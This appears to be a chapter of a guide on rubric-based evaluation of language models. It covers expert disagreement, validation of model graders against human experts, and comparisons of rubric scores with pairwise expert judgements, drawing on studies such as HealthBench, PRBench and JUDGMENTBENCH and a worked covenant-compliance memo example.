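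Who writes the examples may matter too. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested ways to add detail to criteria in *ResearchRubrics*, a benchmark of 101 research questions. According to Han and Kim, concrete examples improved agreement with people, while longer versions written by a language model reduced it. An example such as "swapping corporate bonds for treasury bills" shows what a phrase means, but extra description can add requirements that the expert never intended.

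### When clearer wording settles on the wrong reading

If vague criteria make graders disagree, a team could use those disagreements to find the vague criteria. This would be cheap, because model graders can mark thousands of answers without experts. Han and Kim tested the idea with five model graders from three companies.

The researchers split each rubric into small criteria and used a fifth of the data to find the ones on which the graders disagreed most. A language model then rewrote those criteria, adding examples where suitable ones existed. As a control, the same model rewrote an equal number of less disputed criteria. The researchers kept the remaining data for testing. They fixed their hypotheses and statistical tests before the evaluation, which took about 130,000 grading requests.

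They measured agreement among the five graders with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but works for any number of graders. Agreement with people is measured on a different scale for each dataset, so only the direction and rough size of those changes can be compared across datasets.

| Answers | Change in agreement among model graders | Change in agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
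| News summaries | +0.069 | −0.007 |
| HealthBench replies | −0.012 | −0.023 |
| Chatbot replies | +0.027 | +0.005 |

Only the increase of 0.069 for the news summaries met the researchers' standard for an effect. Rewriting the less disputed criteria for the summaries produced almost no increase, so the gain came from rewriting the disputed ones. But the graders did not agree more with the experts who had rated the summaries. On all three datasets, agreement with people was slightly higher after rewriting the less disputed criteria than after rewriting the disputed ones, although the differences could be due to chance.

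For example, a model asked to clarify the vague Tarn criterion "Discusses the covenant adequately" might write "Explains what the covenant requires and compares Tarn's ratio with the cap." Five graders could all agree that the memo with the 4.0 ratio meets this clearer criterion, even though the credit officer wanted that memo to fail. Disagreement among graders shows where the wording has two readings, but not which one the expert intended. Han and Kim therefore suggest using model graders to find ambiguous criteria, and a small set of human grades or the original instructions to decide what they should mean.

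The HealthBench result is weak evidence either way. The researchers rewrote only 5 of the 34 criteria, a change that affected 15% of the test items, and found no suitable examples to add to those criteria. A Claude model did the rewriting and three of the five graders were also Claude models, so the rewriter may have favoured wording that those graders read in the same way. The researchers didn't test for equivalence, so human agreement could have changed by an amount too small for them to detect.

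### Four ways to settle a disputed mark

Some disputes remain after the writer has added the missing facts and fixed the wording. Suppose five credit officers grade a version of Answer A that ends with "You may want to speak to your bank about this." All five mark C1 and C2 as met, and those two criteria are together worth 19 of the 33 points. Three of the officers also mark C5, worth 3 points, as met, but the other two mark it as not met.

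| Method | What happens to C5 | Memo's score |
|---|---|---|
| Adjudication | The officers discuss it and decide that the memo must say to call before signing | 19/33 = 0.58 |
| Majority vote | It counts as met | 22/33 = 0.67 |
| Dropping the criterion | The rubric loses 3 points | 19/30 = 0.63 |
| Keeping the spread | It counts as 60% met | 20.8/33 = 0.63 |

Adjudication means that experts review a disputed item together, or pass it to another expert, until they reach one decision. OpenAI used it for HealthBench Professional, which *InclusionMed* (2026) describes as 525 cases drawn from clinicians' professional queries, each with its own physician-written rubric. Three or more physicians adjudicated every case over three phases of review. OpenAI selected the 525 cases from 15,079 candidates and deliberately oversampled difficult ones.

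Discussion can uncover a misreading, which voting can't. For example, one of the two officers might have missed that the certificate was still unsigned. Discussion can also produce a better criterion, such as "Advises contacting the lender, and says to do so before signing." But it takes a lot of the experts' time, and the decision may reflect who argued most confidently or who was most senior. Readers of the published rubric then can't tell that the experts initially disagreed.

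Sharma and colleagues had three people work on each ResearchRubrics task in turn. The first wrote the task and its criteria, the second worked with the first until both approved them, and the third independently reviewed everything and made final changes. The benchmark took more than 2,800 hours of human work, or about 28 hours per task, although that may include more than writing rubrics.

A team can save money by bringing in a third expert only for disputes. If two experts each grade 100 items and differ on 20, the third grades only those 20, for a total of 220 judgements instead of 300. However, the first two experts will sometimes make the same mistake, and nobody will review it.

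Majority vote is simple and works well when disagreement comes from careless mistakes. If each officer is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right about 90% of the time. It works badly when experts have different standards, like the schools of thought that Diederich and his colleagues found among essay readers. Suppose 60% of credit officers would accept the vague advice and 40% would not. A panel of three chosen at random would reject it about 35% of the time, so the score would depend partly on which officers were chosen.

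Majority voting also rarely settles disputes in HealthBench, because most cases have two graders and a split between them is a tie. Han and Kim excluded tied cases when they compared model graders with the physicians' majority, which left 654 of the 799 test items. The excluded items are the ones the physicians found hardest to agree on, so any grader will look better on the rest.

Dropping disputed criteria makes the rubric more consistent. Han and Kim describe CalibratedRubric, a method that removes criteria on which model graders disagree. It raised agreement with human grades on *JUDGMENTBENCH*'s legal tasks. But graders also dispute criteria because the quality being graded is hard to judge, and that quality can be the one that matters most. C5, the most disputed of Tarn's criteria, may contain the most useful advice.

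HealthBench would face the same problem if OpenAI dropped its most disputed criteria. Physicians disagreed most about criteria on seeking more context (30.0% of cases) and least about criteria on hedging, or expressing uncertainty (19.2%). Without the context-seeking criteria, models would no longer get credit for asking a patient the right question. Dropping makes more sense for a criterion like the one on follow-up questions that confused the model graders, though the team could just rewrite that one instead.

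**Keeping the spread** means recording how many experts chose each mark. Borgohain and Mariathas favour this because a benchmark based on majority marks counts an error whether the model disagrees with every physician or agrees with a minority of them.

This method needs perhaps five or more graders for each answer, because two can only produce a spread of 0%, 50% or 100%. The team would also have to collect new opinions for every new answer, or else train a model to predict them. A mark of 0.6 also looks like partial credit, but none of the five officers believes that the memo gave 60% of the right advice.

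### Whether the disagreement is worth keeping

Treating disagreement as information makes the most sense while the rubric is still a draft. Experts may disagree because the request omits a fact, a word has two meanings or professional practice really differs, and each cause needs a different fix. A team that immediately accepts the majority mark never finds out which cause it was. The HealthBench results support this, because the clearest cause of disagreement that Borgohain and Mariathas found was missing context, which a team can fix.

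Disagreement also matters to people who use the results. If credit officers split 60–40 on whether to call the lender first, a finance director would want to know that there are two respectable views. A benchmark that counts only one view as correct would reward models for leaving out the other.

The argument for choosing one answer when experts disagree is that a benchmark has to rank models and a training algorithm needs one number for each memo. Recording the split doesn't avoid this. If 60% of experts would award a three-point criterion, it adds 1.8 points to the total, which no longer shows the disagreement. Professions also often settle disagreements without claiming that everyone agrees. A bank has a credit policy so that a borrower's treatment doesn't depend on which officer reads the file, and a rubric can serve the same purpose if the policy's source is stated.

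A team can avoid much of this conflict by keeping every expert's mark while still publishing one score. It can choose the rule for combining marks before grading, then report results separately for undisputed and disputed cases. If two models both score 0.60 overall but one does much better on the undisputed cases, that one is probably the better model. Its lower marks on the disputed cases may only mean that it agrees with the minority of experts.

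The spread in marks is more informative if experts would give the same marks again. If the two officers still reject the vague advice a month later, after hearing the other side, they really disagree, and a score should probably reflect that. If they change their minds, the 60% mostly reflected how they happened to read the memo that day, and a third reading would be more useful than a careful record of the first two. Borgohain and Mariathas make this test their top priority for future work. It would take fairly little work, because the same physicians would only need to regrade a few hundred of their cases.

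## Checking the model grader against expert grades

Once the experts have agreed on what the criteria mean, the credit officer needs to know whether the model grader applies them as she would. The grader is there to save her from marking every memo, so she can mark a sample, ask a colleague to mark the same memos, and see how far the grader's marks differ from theirs.

### Running the check

The procedure has six steps:

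1. Collect answers of mixed quality, ideally from several models.
2. Have at least two experts mark every criterion on every answer, without seeing each other's marks or the grader's.
3. Run each candidate grader on the same answers, with the prompt it will use later.
4. Compare the grader's agreement with the experts to the experts' agreement with each other.
5. Read the grader's errors, sorted by criterion and by whether the grader was too generous or too harsh.
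6. Repeat the check when the grader, its prompt or the kind of answer changes.

For Tarn, 40 memos and six criteria give 240 marks from each officer. If the grader matches one officer on 80% of them, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points. The true margin is wider, because marks on overlapping criteria such as C1, C2 and C4 aren't independent. A sample this size can reveal a bad grader, but it is too small to show which of two good graders is better.

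The sample used to check the grader needs strong answers because they are harder to grade. Rao and Callison-Burch had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash grade reports by three AI research tools on 65 questions. The two graders agreed on 83% of marks for the weakest tool's reports, but only 75% for the best tool's. A team that tests its grader mainly on poor answers will probably overestimate how well it grades.

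*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) follows most of these steps. Three chief physicians who had not worked on the rubrics independently marked answers to 159 questions, three for each of 53 diseases or conditions. The study scores each physician against the mark the other two agree on, or against a fourth physician's decision if they disagree. The model grader passes if its macro F1 is at least the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its 95% confidence interval includes their mean.

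That rule is lenient. With three physicians, the lower quartile falls between the lowest score and the middle one, so a grader can pass while scoring lower than two of them. The second condition also gets easier to meet as the sample shrinks, because the interval widens. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote all the answers, so the check doesn't test how the grader handles another model's style.

### The PRBench and HealthBench graders

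To choose a grader for PRBench, Akyürek and colleagues compared three models with the two experts who marked answers on 101 tasks. Each model's figures are its average agreement with the two experts.

| Grader | Cohen's kappa | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.802 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 | 0.801 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.765 |
| The other expert | 0.589 | 0.813 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 is the weakest on both measures. Akyürek and colleagues chose o4-mini because it was about as good as GPT-4.1 and cheaper.

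The experts' kappa and macro F1 are inconsistent. When two graders mark the same items as met or not met, macro F1 can't be higher than (1 + kappa) / 2. The three models' figures are within this limit, but the experts' macro F1 is 0.813 in the table, above their limit of (1 + 0.589) / 2 = 0.795. Either one figure is wrong or they come from different sets of marks. If the kappa is right, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini agree with an expert as well as another expert does. If the macro F1 is right, the experts' kappa must be at least 0.626, and both models agree with an expert slightly less than another expert does.

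HealthBench uses GPT-4.1 as its grader, and Borgohain and Mariathas report that the model's macro F1 against physicians is 0.709. The physicians' kappa with each other is about 0.36, which implies a macro F1 of at most 0.68, so GPT-4.1 seems to agree with physicians at least as well as they agree with each other. But the result depends on the cases. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of the benchmark, reports that English-language graders scored only 0.667 to 0.674 on 52 of the original cases, where the physicians' agreement with each other was 0.728.

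Before using the HealthBench grader on Google's AI Overviews (the summaries that appear with search results), *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reran the check on 3,000 of the original cases and got 0.707. Rerunning the check is an easy way to catch a wrong prompt or setting. But the check covers only the 34 consensus criteria, and physicians wrote 85% of the 41,180 criteria in the new study, each for a single conversation. So the 0.707 is weak evidence about how well GPT-4.1 applies those conversation-specific criteria.

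The same caution applies when developers use a grader for training, because the model's answers keep changing and the grader's errors can grow as the model learns which mistakes earn points.

### Whether matching an expert is enough

Teams usually aim for a model grader that agrees with an expert as often as another expert does. No grader could match every expert, since experts disagree. If a bank accepts marks from either of two officers, it has little reason to reject a grader that agrees with each officer as often as they agree with each other.

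A grader can meet this target and still make many mistakes. Suppose the two officers agree on 80 of 100 marks. On the other 20, the grader has to match one officer and contradict the other, so those marks add 10 to its average agreement with the two. To average 80, it needs to match them on only 70 of the 80 marks they agree about, so it can contradict both officers on the remaining 10.

A third officer who agreed with each of the other two 80% of the time would also meet the target, so a grader that meets it is about as reliable as one more expert. That may be fine for a benchmark that averages over a thousand tasks, but a team that pays for adjudication wants marks more reliable than a single expert's.

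In *JHealthBench-L*, two physicians' marks had a macro F1 of 0.756 against each other, and 0.858 and 0.898 against the adjudicated marks. A model grader that scored 0.756 against the adjudicated marks would match the physicians' agreement with each other but make roughly twice as many mistakes as they did.

The physicians have an unfair advantage in that comparison, because the adjudicated marks come largely from their own. When they agree, their mark normally stands, and when they disagree, the adjudicated mark has to match one of theirs. Their average of 0.878 is therefore what their agreement rate of 0.756 predicts, (1 + 0.756) / 2, and a physician who hadn't taken part would probably score lower. The clinical reasoning study avoided this problem by scoring each physician against the others.

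The direction of the errors matters too. An officer's errors partly cancel out over many memos if she is sometimes generous and sometimes harsh, but a grader that always errs towards "met" raises every score. In Rao and Callison-Burch's comparison of research reports, Gemini 3 Flash gave the "met" mark in 452 of the 600 cases where its mark differed from Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

### Giving the same mark every time

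A cheaper test is to run the grader several times on the same answers. If its marks change, it is unreliable, but consistent marks can still be wrong. For example, a grader that doesn't recognise "leverage" as debt divided by EBITDA could fail the same correct memo on C1 in every run.

Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026), in *SWE Atlas*, a benchmark of 284 software engineering tasks, tested three kinds of agreement separately.

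| Comparison | Sample | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 with itself, over five runs | 510 marks | 0.983 |
| Three different models with each other | 1,306 marks | 0.739 to 0.837 |
| Three models with human graders | 200 marks | 0.78 to 0.88 |

Opus 4.5 almost always gave the same marks when it graded the same work again. Its agreement with people was lower, at 0.88, but still high compared with that of PRBench's graders. Raghavendra and colleagues attribute the agreement between models to narrow, self-contained criteria, which may also explain the agreement with people.

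Opus 4.5 was chosen as the grader because it agreed best with the human graders, ahead of GPT-5 at 0.84. With 200 marks, that lead is probably only about four marks. The answers came from Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, so Opus 4.5 marked some of its own answers, and the sample is too small to rule out that it favoured them.

Grading errors also matter more when criteria are mandatory, as with vetoes. *SWE Atlas* requires an answer to a question about a codebase to satisfy every criterion, and there are 10.5 on average. A grader that was right 94% of the time on each criterion would pass only about half of all perfect answers if its errors were independent. The real pass rate is probably higher, because errors tend to cluster on a few difficult criteria.

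### Sorting errors by type

Rao and Callison-Burch used keywords to sort the 931 criteria for the research reports into types. Some criteria belong to more than one type. The table shows how often Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash disagreed on criteria of each type.

| What the criterion asks for | Marks | Graders disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| A quantity | 30 | 36.7% |
| Critical analysis | 513 | 27.9% |
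| A mention of something | 1,107 | 21.5% |
| An explanation | 2,061 | 21.1% |
| A comparison | 597 | 19.8% |
| A list | 27 | 14.8% |
| Depth | 84 | 14.3% |
| All criteria | 2,793 | 21.5% |

Critical analysis is the clearest problem, since two graders can easily differ on whether a report has properly weighed a method's limitations. The high disagreement on quantities is surprising, because numbers should be easy to check, but it comes from only ten criteria applied to three reports each. These figures measure disagreement between two models, not error against an expert's grades, so the low disagreement on depth might only mean that both graders were equally lenient.

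On the chemistry exam answers, Gemini 3 Flash matched the teaching assistants on 81% of 819 marks, with a kappa of 0.59. But its kappa on individual criteria ranged from −0.39 to 0.93. The lowest was for a criterion that gave credit for a partial explanation of how potential energy relates to ionization energy. On that criterion, Gemini matched the assistants on only 5 of 32 answers.

The cause may be an unwritten convention. The rubric had one criterion for a full explanation, worth about two points, and another for a partial one, worth about one. The assistants probably treated them as alternatives, so they didn't also give the partial mark to a student with a full explanation. A grader that sees only the partial criterion would reasonably mark a full explanation as meeting it. Changing the partial criterion to "explains the relationship only partially" might fix most of these errors, but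 a team that looked only at the overall kappa wouldn't find them.

### Noticing what is missing

In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested graders on clinical notes that software drafts from recorded consultations. They built 500 pairs, each with a clean note and a copy containing one error. The copy omitted a fact in 298 pairs and added or changed something in the other 202. The graders read the transcript and scored each note separately. Fox and colleagues measured how often the flawed note got the lower score, with ties counting as half, so guessing would score 50%.

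Across eight grader designs, the flawed note got the lower score 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an addition or a change, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission. The designs differed in whether the prompt asked about completeness, whether the grader answered yes or no or gave a score, and how many times it ran. Among the designs that gave scores, the best one flagged 8.3% of notes with omissions but also 6.5% of clean ones, so it was nearly useless for detecting omissions in a single note. Fox and colleagues suggest that omissions are harder to catch because, unlike an added sentence, they leave nothing in the note to check against the transcript.

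The graders did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one. One version of this method caught 24.6% of notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of clean notes. Another caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Neither worked when the omitted fact still appeared elsewhere in the note. All eight grader designs ran without extra reasoning time and with a short limit on answer length, so these results may understate what a grader with more time could do.

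Because a task-specific rubric already lists the facts, marking C3, which requires the 15 days, should be easier than judging whether the memo is complete. The criteria to worry about are broad ones, such as "Covers all the material risks", and negative ones that describe an absence, such as "Does not mention the cure period". The credit officer can test whether the grader detects a missing fact by deleting the sentence about the 15 days from a good memo and checking whether the mark on C3 changes. She then has to read the whole memo to make sure the fact is gone and the text still reads naturally. Of Fox and colleagues' 126 attempts to remove a fact completely, only 71 passed their checks, and most of the others failed because the fact was still in the note or the note no longer read naturally.

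Fox and colleagues also had models grade how serious each missing fact was. Without a written scale, the kappa between two models was 0.177, barely better than chance. With a scale describing each severity level, it was 0.662. The scale may not explain the whole improvement, because the first figure comes from two generations of the same model family grading 171 facts, while the second comes from models of different families grading 683. In a small check against human judgment, a clinician from outside the study applied the scale without seeing the existing grades. The clinician gave the same grade on 9 of 12 findings and was one level off on the other three.

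### Putting a marked example in the prompt

A marked example may help a grader that misapplies criteria experts can apply. ByteDance's ShotJudge, the grading method for *Xpertbench*, uses one for every task. Experts mark a GPT-5 answer on each criterion and write their reasons, and senior experts check the marks. The grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, sees the task, the rubric and the marked answer before grading another model's answer.

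In ByteDance's test, the grader and the experts agreed 52.0 percentage points more often than they disagreed, which means they agreed 76% of the time if every comparison counted as one or the other. ByteDance reports that this is significantly better than the same kind of grader without an example, but gives no figure for that grader, so the size of the gain is unknown. Because the method needs expert labour, it covers only 245 of the benchmark's 1,346 tasks. GPT-5 is on the leaderboard, and the grader may judge it more accurately than the other models because the grader is given a GPT-5 answer with correct marks.

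Other tests of examples found small effects. Five marked examples raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy on the chemistry answers from 78.0% to 80.7%. With the examples, 54 marks improved, but 32 that had been right became wrong. On Rao and Callison-Burch's synthetic chatbot conversations, removing the examples lowered accuracy by 0.6 points for Gemini 3 Flash and 2.7 points for GPT-5.4-nano, but raised it by 2.1 points for Llama 3.1 8B. These differences come from single runs, so some could be due to chance.

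### Removing criteria that graders can't apply

Another option is to drop the criteria that graders apply unreliably. *CalibratedRubric* (2026) has at least three model graders mark the same answers and gives each criterion a score:

score = (answers on which all graders agree + 1) / (answers graded + 2)

Suppose three graders mark 20 Tarn memos and all agree on 19 of them for C1 and on 9 for C5. C1 scores (19 + 1)/(20 + 2) = 0.91 and C5 scores (9 + 1)/(20 + 2) = 0.45. A cutoff of 0.80, the strictest that *CalibratedRubric* tested, keeps C1 and removes C5. Adding 1 to the numerator and 2 to the denominator keeps a criterion from passing on too little evidence. If the graders marked only two memos and agreed on both, the score would be 3/4 = 0.75, which is below the cutoff.

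On *JUDGMENTBENCH*'s legal tasks, filtering criteria at the strictest cutoff raised agreement with human marks from 0.604 to 0.743, though part of that gain probably comes from grading fewer and easier criteria. The score used for filtering had a correlation of only 0.127 with agreement with human marks. Model graders can also be unanimous and wrong. They marked between 55.6% and 62.9% of the criteria as met, while people marked 47.1%, and filtering didn't remove all of the difference.

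*Prosa* (2026), a benchmark of real chats in Brazilian Portuguese, removes any criterion whose mark changes across three runs of the same grader, which is a reasonable test of whether the grader can apply it. It also removes criteria that all 16 evaluated models meet or that all of them fail. These criteria don't help to rank the models, but they can still show what the models get wrong. If all 16 accepted Tarn's add-back and said that the company complied, the filters would remove C1, C2, C4 and C6. The remaining rubric would give full marks for mentioning the 15 days and telling the lender.

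## Rubric scores compared with experts' overall judgement

The rubric can rank the memos wrongly even when a model grader marks every criterion exactly as the credit officer would. Her weights once gave 0.70 to the hedged memo, which never says whether Tarn has breached its cap, and 0.67 to Answer A, which says that it has. If asked which memo to give the finance director, she would probably choose Answer A.

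A rubric therefore needs another check, in which experts read whole answers and pick the better one. But if their choices disagree with the rubric, it isn't obvious which is right, because each defines quality in its own way. In *JUDGMENTBENCH*, Yang and colleagues tried to get around this by creating answers of different quality and testing which method ranked them in the intended order.

### Thirty legal tasks at three levels of quality

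The 30 tasks come from BigLaw Bench and include revising an indemnification clause and drafting questions for a first client interview. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the answers. Its instructions set six qualities (analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgement and nuance) to the same level, either "excellent", "good" or "intermediate". It wrote 50 answers to each task at each level, so that the result wouldn't depend on one unusually good draft.

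An attorney with over 30 years of experience thought the differences between the answers resembled those in junior lawyers' work. GPT-5.4 preferred the excellent answer to the good one 69% of the time, and the good one to the intermediate one 67% of the time. With some other ways of varying quality, such as using models of different sizes, it preferred the better answer up to 90% of the time, but Yang and colleagues didn't want the choices to be too easy.

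Fifty-one lawyers took part, 11 from two large US firms and 40 recruited through the data company Snorkel AI. Their median experience was 10 years. For each task, a lawyer received one answer at each of three levels and either scored all three with the rubric or chose the better answer in each pair. The lawyers switched methods with every new task. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise choices.

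### Which method recovered the order

Individual lawyers chose the answer at the higher level 66.9% of the time. With the rubric, the answer at the higher level got the higher score 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50%.

The researchers also pooled all the judgements on each task to see whether they put the three levels in the intended order. They averaged the rubric scores and fitted the Bradley-Terry model to the pairwise choices. This model gives each level a strength, so that a level with strength 3 beats one with strength 1 three times out of four. They compared the resulting orders with the intended one using Spearman's rank correlation. With three levels, it is 1 for the intended order, 0.5 if two neighbours are swapped and −1 for the reverse, and random orders average 0. The mean over the 30 tasks was 0.908 for pairwise choices and 0.150 for rubric scores.

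The gap in rank correlation is much wider than the gap in individual judgements because pooling judgements magnifies a small advantage. There were about 17 choices for each pair of levels on each task. If each choice is right 66.9% of the time and the choices are independent, a majority of 17 will be right about 93% of the time. The correlations are therefore more relevant to a benchmark that can pay for 17 opinions, while a bank that asks one officer to choose between two memos should expect accuracy closer to 66.9%.

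Pairwise choices were also faster, with a median of 1.9 minutes each against 4.7 minutes for a rubric score.

The table shows how often the pooled judgements put two levels in the right order. It also includes results for GPT-5.4 as a grader and for rubric scores recalculated without penalties.

| Grader and method | Good above intermediate | Excellent above good | Excellent above intermediate |
|---|---|---|---|
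| Lawyers, rubric | 60% | 53% | 57% |
| Lawyers, rubric without penalties | 63% | 53% | 63% |
| Lawyers, pairwise choice | 93% | 83% | 97% |
| GPT-5.4, rubric | 50% | 23% | 37% |
| GPT-5.4, rubric without penalties | 73% | 57% | 83% |
| GPT-5.4, pairwise choice | 87% | 57% | 70% |

With only 30 tasks, the lawyers' rubric results are statistically indistinguishable from chance. Yang and colleagues tested eight model graders, and individual pairwise choices beat rubric scores for every one. The gap was widest for Claude Opus 4.8, at 89.0% for pairwise choices against 46.5% for rubric scores, though that model may find it easier to recognise the better work of its own predecessor.

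### Why the rubrics missed it

When the lawyers' marks were compared on single criteria, the better and the worse answer had earned the same number of points in about three quarters of the comparisons.

Narrow criteria normally produce many ties. If 85% of answers at each of two quality levels meet a criterion, an answer from one level will get the same mark as an answer from the other 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of the time. For Tarn, an intermediate memo and an excellent one would probably both give the 4.5 ratio and earn the 9 points for C1. Both would also get 5 points for C4, even if the excellent memo explained much better why the add-back doesn't count.

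The comparisons that weren't ties are more worrying. The excellent answer earned more points than the intermediate one in 14.1% of comparisons and fewer in 10.5%, so when the marks differed, the better answer scored higher only 57% of the time. These rubrics average 13 criteria, and one has only two, so they may be too short for such small advantages to add up to the right order.

Part of the cause may be that the rubrics measure a narrower range of qualities than the researchers varied. Yang and colleagues matched 67 of 84 criteria from five of the rubrics to the six qualities, but most of those 67 matched completeness. The lawyers' scores were spread widely, so bunching near the maximum is an unlikely explanation.

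Penalties made little difference to the lawyers' results but a large difference to GPT-5.4's. As the intended quality rose, GPT-5.4 awarded more positive points on average (9.4, 9.9 and 10.3) but also deducted more (1.9, 2.3 and 3.0). The net scores were 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3, so the answers meant to be excellent scored lowest. Without the deductions, GPT-5.4's rubric scores recovered the pooled order about as well as its pairwise choices did.

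GPT-5.4's deductions may still have been correct, because the excellent answers were longer and had more room for irrelevant material and invented facts. Without penalties, the score counts only what an answer covers, which favours long answers.

### How much of the advantage was length

The excellent answers were typically twice as long as the intermediate ones. In 99.3% of the lawyers' comparisons, the higher-level answer was the longer one. Always picking the longer answer would therefore have been more accurate than every lawyer and every model grader in the study.

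To measure how much length mattered, Yang and colleagues asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 of their earlier pairs again. The excellent answer in each pair stayed the same, but Claude rewrote the lower-quality one, which had been shorter, to be longer by about the same number of words. For example, if the excellent answer had 2,000 words and the intermediate one 1,000, the new intermediate answer had about 3,000.

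The lawyers had chosen the excellent answer 70.3% of the time in the original pairs. Now they chose it 43.7% of the time. Yang and colleagues interpret the change with a simple model, in which L is the effect of length and Q is the effect of everything else, both in percentage points:

original pairs: 50 + Q + L = 70.3

reversed lengths: 50 + Q − L = 43.7

Solving these gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0, so length accounts for about 66% of the original 20.3-point advantage over guessing. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 44% to 94%.

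The model assumes that rewriting changed only length. If the extra 2,000 words contained useful analysis, the lawyers had a good reason to prefer the longer answer, and the 66% overstates their bias. If the extra words were padding that annoyed them, the 66% understates it. Length and quality are hard to separate in legal work because covering another exception takes more words.

Under the model, lawyers would choose the excellent answer 57.0% of the time if length gave neither answer an advantage. That is close to the rubric's 54.2%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because length may also have affected the rubric scores. The follow-up collected only pairwise choices, so it can't show whether padding would affect rubric scores less than it affects those choices.

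### Artificial levels and one set of rubrics

The intended order may also be a poor measure of quality. Lawyers with four to seven years of experience chose the higher level 74% of the time, compared with only 56% for those with 20 years or more. The senior group had only seven lawyers, so the difference could be due to chance. If it isn't, two decades of practice are unlikely to have made them worse at recognising good work. They may have valued something that the prompt didn't vary, such as getting to the point.

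Real memos are also rarely better in every way. One might have deep analysis but careless quotations. Yang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on such mixed answers, and it identified the better one 58% of the time by choosing between answers and 45% of the time with the rubric. This suggests that, at least for GPT-5.4, the advantage of choosing doesn't depend on one answer being better in all six qualities.

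The study used only the rubrics that Harvey supplied. Better ones might narrow the gap, and anyone can test new rubrics because the answers and the lawyers' choices are public. Results from other studies are mixed. In *Rubricon* (2026), which presents a method for generating rubrics with a model, every method tested had fairly low agreement with human preferences, although the test set, RubricBench, consists of deliberately difficult cases. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) cites four studies in which rubric grading correlated well with human judgement. In one of them, HealthBench, physicians checked the grader's marks on single criteria. A grader can do well on that test even if the rubric's total score ranks the wrong answer first.

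### Whether experts can list what they value

Education researchers debated this long before language models. Yang and colleagues cite Sadler's *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* (2009) and Bloxham, Boyd and Orr's *Mark my words* (2011) for the view that experienced markers recognise some qualities they can't list in advance.

If a Tarn memo opened with "Don't sign the certificate yet," the credit officer would see immediately that its writer had thought about what the director was about to do. She probably wouldn't have thought of a criterion for the opening sentence beforehand. She could add one afterwards, but the next good memo might impress her in another way she hadn't foreseen.

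Pollitt (2012) defends the alternative in *The Method of Adaptive Comparative Judgement*. In his version, a computer uses the judges' earlier choices to decide which pairs to show them next. The officer doesn't have to explain her choice, so she can give credit for the memo's good opening without having written a criterion for it.

Comparative judgement becomes less convenient as the number of answers grows. In *JUDGMENTBENCH*, three answers made three pairs, so both methods needed three judgements per task. With 20 models, each task would need 20 rubric scores or, if every pair were compared, 190 comparisons. At the median times, the scores would take about an hour and a half and the comparisons about six hours. A computer that chooses pairs well can skip most of them, and the two methods would take the same time at 49 pairs. The lawyers' times may also make comparison look faster than it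 is, because each answer appeared in two of the three pairs and took less reading the second time.

The main argument for rubrics is that someone can audit them. The credit officer can learn from a ranking that one memo beat another, but not that the loser left out the 15 days. If a colleague thinks C3 has too much weight, they can lower it from 6 to 3 and recalculate every score, which isn't possible with a preference. Yang and colleagues could trace GPT-5.4's odd ranking to its deductions only because rubric scores break down into parts.

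Akyürek and colleagues make a similar case for PRBench, calling preference rankings coarse, noisy and hard to interpret. Their category scores show developers what to improve, since models do relatively well at following instructions and worse at showing how they reached a conclusion. They also found little sign that longer answers scored better. Three of the models with the longest answers wrote nearly twice as much as the best-scoring ones. Because this compares different models, it is weaker evidence than a test that changes only the length.

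Yang and colleagues suggest that experts could combine the methods by using a rubric to guide a pairwise choice instead of adding up its points. The officer could check the ratio and the breach first, then decide which memo she would rather send.

### Essays that beat the students

In the Korean study *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, Park and Han (2026) analysed the marks that three undergraduates majoring in Korean gave to 30 argumentative essays. Students had written six of the essays, and four language models, including GPT-4o, had written the other 24. On a rubric of 16 criteria worth 100 points in total, the models' essays averaged 71.79 and the students' 53.44.

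| Criterion | Maximum | Students | Models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and standard usage | 10 | 5.28 | 10.00 | +4.72 |
| Suitable register | 5 | 1.39 | 4.86 | +3.47 |
| Natural Korean phrasing | 5 | 3.89 | 2.71 | −1.18 |
| Creative content | 10 | 4.44 | 1.39 | −3.06 |
| All 16 criteria | 100 | 53.44 | 71.79 | +18.35 |

The first two criteria account for 8.19 points, or 44.7% of the gap. Spelling is worth 10 points, as much as creative content, and an essay gets all 10 if errors affect fewer than 1% of its words. Every spelling mark for a model's essay was 10. Language models rarely misspell words, so they get these points almost automatically, and the criterion can't distinguish one model's essay from another's.

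The rubric's writers chose to give expression, which includes spelling and register, 50 of the 100 points, while the national framework they adapted gives it 10 of 45. But these weights don't fully explain the models' lead. Without the spelling and register criteria, the models would still lead by about 10 points out of the remaining 85, and they stayed ahead when Park and Han weighted all 16 criteria equally.

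The students did better on creative content and natural phrasing, but the three readers barely agreed on these. Park and Han measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, where 1 means that the readers' marks are identical. For the average of the three readers' marks, the correlation was 0.82 for the total, 0.41 for creative content and 0.23 for natural phrasing. One reader marked every model above the students for natural phrasing, and another marked every model below them. The total looks reliable partly because it includes things that are easy to count, on which the readers agreed.

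The study is small, with only two student essays at each of three school levels. The readers also helped write the rubric after learning which of an earlier set of essays came from models, and they guessed each essay's source while marking it. They didn't choose the better essay in each pair, so the study can't show whether they would have preferred the students' work overall. But it shows that when a rubric is written for one kind of writer, another kind can earn points for things that take it no effort.

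### Where benchmark scores stand

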